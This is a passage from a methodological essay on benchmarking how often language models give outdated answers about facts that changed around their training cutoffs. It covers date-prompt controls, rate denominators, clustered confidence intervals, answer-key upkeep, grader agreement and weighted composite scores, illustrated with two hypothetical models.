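A second attempt can also succeed by chance. When *ViAdminShift* put the same plain questions to Claude Sonnet 5.5 three times, only 56% of the wards received the same label every time. The benchmark should therefore also repeat the plain question. Suppose that 84 of 120 outdated answers become correct when a date is added, and 6 become correct when the plain question is repeated. The date then accounts for about 78 of the corrections, or 65% of the outdated answers.

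The benchmark should also ask the dated version of questions that the model answered correctly about facts that could have changed but did not. This is a control for models that treat any date as a hint that the answer has changed. A date should hardly help with facts that changed after the cutoff. If it often does, the assumed cutoff is probably too early.

The comparison fails if the model already has the date when it reads the plain question. *ViAdminShift* accessed GPT-5.5 through a reseller and didn't provide a date, but the model still gave the correct date in all seven checks. Testers can check for this by asking the model for the date in a separate conversation before they start.

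### Which questions to divide by

Suppose that 200 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions have answers that changed after a model's cutoff, and that the model gives outdated answers to 60 of those questions. The outdated-answer rate is 6% across all questions, but 30% across the questions where this error could occur.

The 6% depends on the choice of questions as much as on the model. If the designers had included 400 such questions instead of 200 in a benchmark of the same size, the same model would have given about 120 outdated answers. The overall rate would have doubled to 12%, while the rate within the group would have stayed at 30%. Dividing the overall rate by the group's share of the benchmark gives the rate within the group, here 6%/0.2 = 30%.

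If the model abstained on 65 of the 200 questions, it attempted 135, and 44% of those attempts were outdated. This third rate is useful to someone who has received an answer about a recently changed fact, but someone choosing a model also needs the abstention rate. Unmatched answers can occur on any question, so the benchmark should calculate their main rate over all 1,000 questions.

### A report for two models

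Two hypothetical models, D and E, answer the same 1,000 questions. The correct answer never changes for 300 of them, changed before the cutoff for 300, changed after it for 200, and could have changed but did not for 200. Each table cell shows the count, the rate and a 95% confidence interval.

| Result | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 400 of 1,000: 40% (37–43) | 400 of 1,000: 40% (37–43) |
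| Abstained, all questions | 250 of 1,000: 25% (22–28) | 250 of 1,000: 25% (22–28) |
| Unmatched, all questions | 105 of 1,000: 10.5% (9–13) | 280 of 1,000: 28% (25–31) |
| Outdated, changed before the cutoff | 120 of 300: 40% (35–46) | 10 of 300: 3% (2–6) |
| Outdated, changed after the cutoff | 125 of 200: 62.5% (56–69) | 60 of 200: 30% (24–37) |
| Correct, could have changed but did not | 120 of 200: 60% (53–67) | 65 of 200: 32.5% (26–39) |
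| Outdated answers before the cutoff that a date corrects | 84 of 120: 70% (61–77) | 5 of 10: 50% (24–76) |

The two models have the same accuracy and tie on the other common scores. Both gave 350 wrong answers and abstained 250 times, so both have an F1 of 0.46 and an Omniscience Index of 5.

The lower rows show that Models D and E need different fixes. Model D gives outdated answers to 40% of the questions whose answers changed before its training cutoff. Adding a date to the prompt corrects most of them, so the model has learned many new facts that it doesn't use by default. Model E rarely gives outdated answers but gives many more that were never correct, so it would gain more from training that rewards abstention.

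Model D also gives about twice as many outdated answers as E about facts that changed after the cutoff. Its accuracy on facts that could have changed but did not is also about twice as high, so it had learned more of the answers that were correct at the cutoff. Its answers about such facts need a warning to users that they may have changed.

The last row is almost useless for Model E. The model had only ten outdated answers to repeat, so its true recovery rate could be anywhere from 24% to 76%. A report that printed "50%" without the count would hide this uncertainty.

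These intervals assume that each question is an independent test, which is often untrue. In *ViAdminShift*, the 80 test wards came from only 24 old provinces, and a model that answers correctly about one ward will probably answer correctly about its neighbours. If a model gets none of 80 independent questions right, its true accuracy could still be as high as 4.5%. If only the 24 provinces count as independent, it could be as high as 14.2%. *ViAdminShift* therefore resamples whole provinces to calculate its intervals. A benchmark with several questions about one event, or several wordings of one question, should likewise resample each of those groups as a unit.

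### The cost of a live answer key

The most serious practical objection to this design is that three of the four groups need regular checks. Kim and colleagues report that RealTime QA, which took its questions from weekly news, stopped being updated because manual curation cost too much. *AntiLeakBench* describes both RealTime QA and another benchmark, KoLA, as barely updated.

Automation removes most of this work. The program behind *AntiLeakBench* downloads the latest copy of Wikidata, finds the facts that have changed and writes new questions without human help. In TDBench, a change to the database automatically changes the questions and answers that depend on it. Checking the 700 changeable questions in the example would cost about $42, at the six cents per question that Jiang and colleagues estimated for searches.

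People still need to check the benchmark's answers. Reviewers found that 96.7% of the answers to simple questions in *AntiLeakBench* were correct. At that rate, about 23 of 700 answers would be wrong, which is more than the ten outdated answers Model E gave about changes before the cutoff. Reviewers should start with the timelines that have changed since the last release, and with questions on which several models give the same unmatched answer. The models may all be wrong, but their agreement is an easy way to find entries worth checking.

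Dated releases also limit the upkeep. *ViAdminShift* describes Vietnam's map on 1 July 2025, and its maintainers plan to leave each released version unchanged and build later ones from newer official sources. Several provinces and communes changed their legal status in 2026, but only four of the 7,995 items depend on that difference. The answer to the undated question "Which club does Ronaldo play for?" can change after the evaluation date, and an old release would then mark the new answer wrong. Testers who use an old release should ask only the version of the question that states a date.

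Each release also moves some questions between groups, because a previously stable fact may have changed. Scores from different releases are therefore not directly comparable unless the maintainers run at least one older model on both. The maintainers should also publish corrections. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra has a dated list of changes, including health scores that the company revised after finding a mistake in its test settings.

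Publishing every question would let developers train on the answers. Jackson and colleagues released only 10% of their questions, chosen so that overall scores on the public set stay close to scores on the full set. A benchmark about changing facts could do the same, though outsiders would have to trust the maintainers' timelines for the unreleased questions.

### Unknown and different cutoffs

The groups depend on each model's training cutoff, which developers may not disclose or may state inaccurately. Cutoffs also differ, so a group can contain more questions for one model than for another. Vietnam's reform came after the cutoff of a model with data up to January 2025, but before that of Claude Fable 5.1, whose stated cutoff is June 2026.

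One solution is to report outdated answers by the year the fact changed, for example "outdated on 10% of the facts that changed in 2024 and 45% of those that changed in 2025." This doesn't require knowing a model's training cutoff, and every model gets the same questions. A benchmark could then also group the same answers by whether the fact changed before or after the model's cutoff. It could estimate the cutoff from dated questions and leave out changes within three months of the estimate.

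This margin makes new models difficult to test. With a cutoff at the end of June 2026 and an evaluation date of 5 December, only about two months of changes would remain. If a tenth of public posts get a new holder each year, finding 200 changes would require timelines for about 11,000 posts. For the newest models, the group of facts that changed after the cutoff will therefore be small at first, and its results will have wide intervals.

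### Graders who disagree

*ViAdminShift* compares its program's labels with those of its two authors, who labelled 200 replies without seeing the program's labels or each other's. The two agreed with each other on 97% of the replies. One agreed with the program on 93% and the other on 92%. A disagreement rate of 7% over 1,000 replies would affect 70 labels, which is as many as Model E's total number of outdated answers. The rate across all replies might be lower, because the sample contained equal numbers from each of the program's categories and therefore many unusual replies.

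A grader can agree with human labels on most replies and still miscount rare errors, so a benchmark should publish precision and recall for each label, along with a sample of replies and their human labels. If most disagreements concern replies that name two answers, a clearer rule for grading those replies will help more than a better grading model.

### One score, with visible weights

Many users want one number, and a table with seven rows does not tell them which model to choose. A weighted score can give them one if it states how costly each error is. Let a correct answer earn 1 point and an abstention 0, and let *w*ₒ and *w*ᵤ be the costs of an outdated and an unmatched answer. Then

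score = correct answers − *w*ₒ × outdated answers − *w*ᵤ × unmatched answers

Changing the weights changes which of the two models comes first:

| Cost of an outdated answer | Cost of an unmatched answer | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 102.5 | 190 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 172.5 | 85 |

Both sets of unequal weights are reasonable for some users. A service for voters might penalize outdated answers more heavily, because an old deadline can be hard to detect when official pages from the last election still show it. Someone researching a company's history might penalize hallucinated answers more heavily, because a former chief executive is at least a real person connected to the company, while an invented name gives the researcher nothing to follow up.

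Jackson and colleagues suggest a milder penalty of half a point per wrong answer for a future version of their index. A model that answered every question and got half of them right would then score 25 instead of 0, ahead of one that always abstained. This fixes the awkward rank of a model that refuses everything, but D and E would still tie, because all wrong answers would lose the same number of points.

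A benchmark can also publish how much the penalties for the two errors must differ for the ranking to change. Suppose Model D had answered another 35 questions correctly instead of abstaining. It would then lead with equal weights, and Model E would overtake it only if outdated answers were penalized at least 0.2 points more than unmatched ones. Readers who know roughly how much worse one error is than the other can use that figure to choose a model without accepting anyone else's weights.
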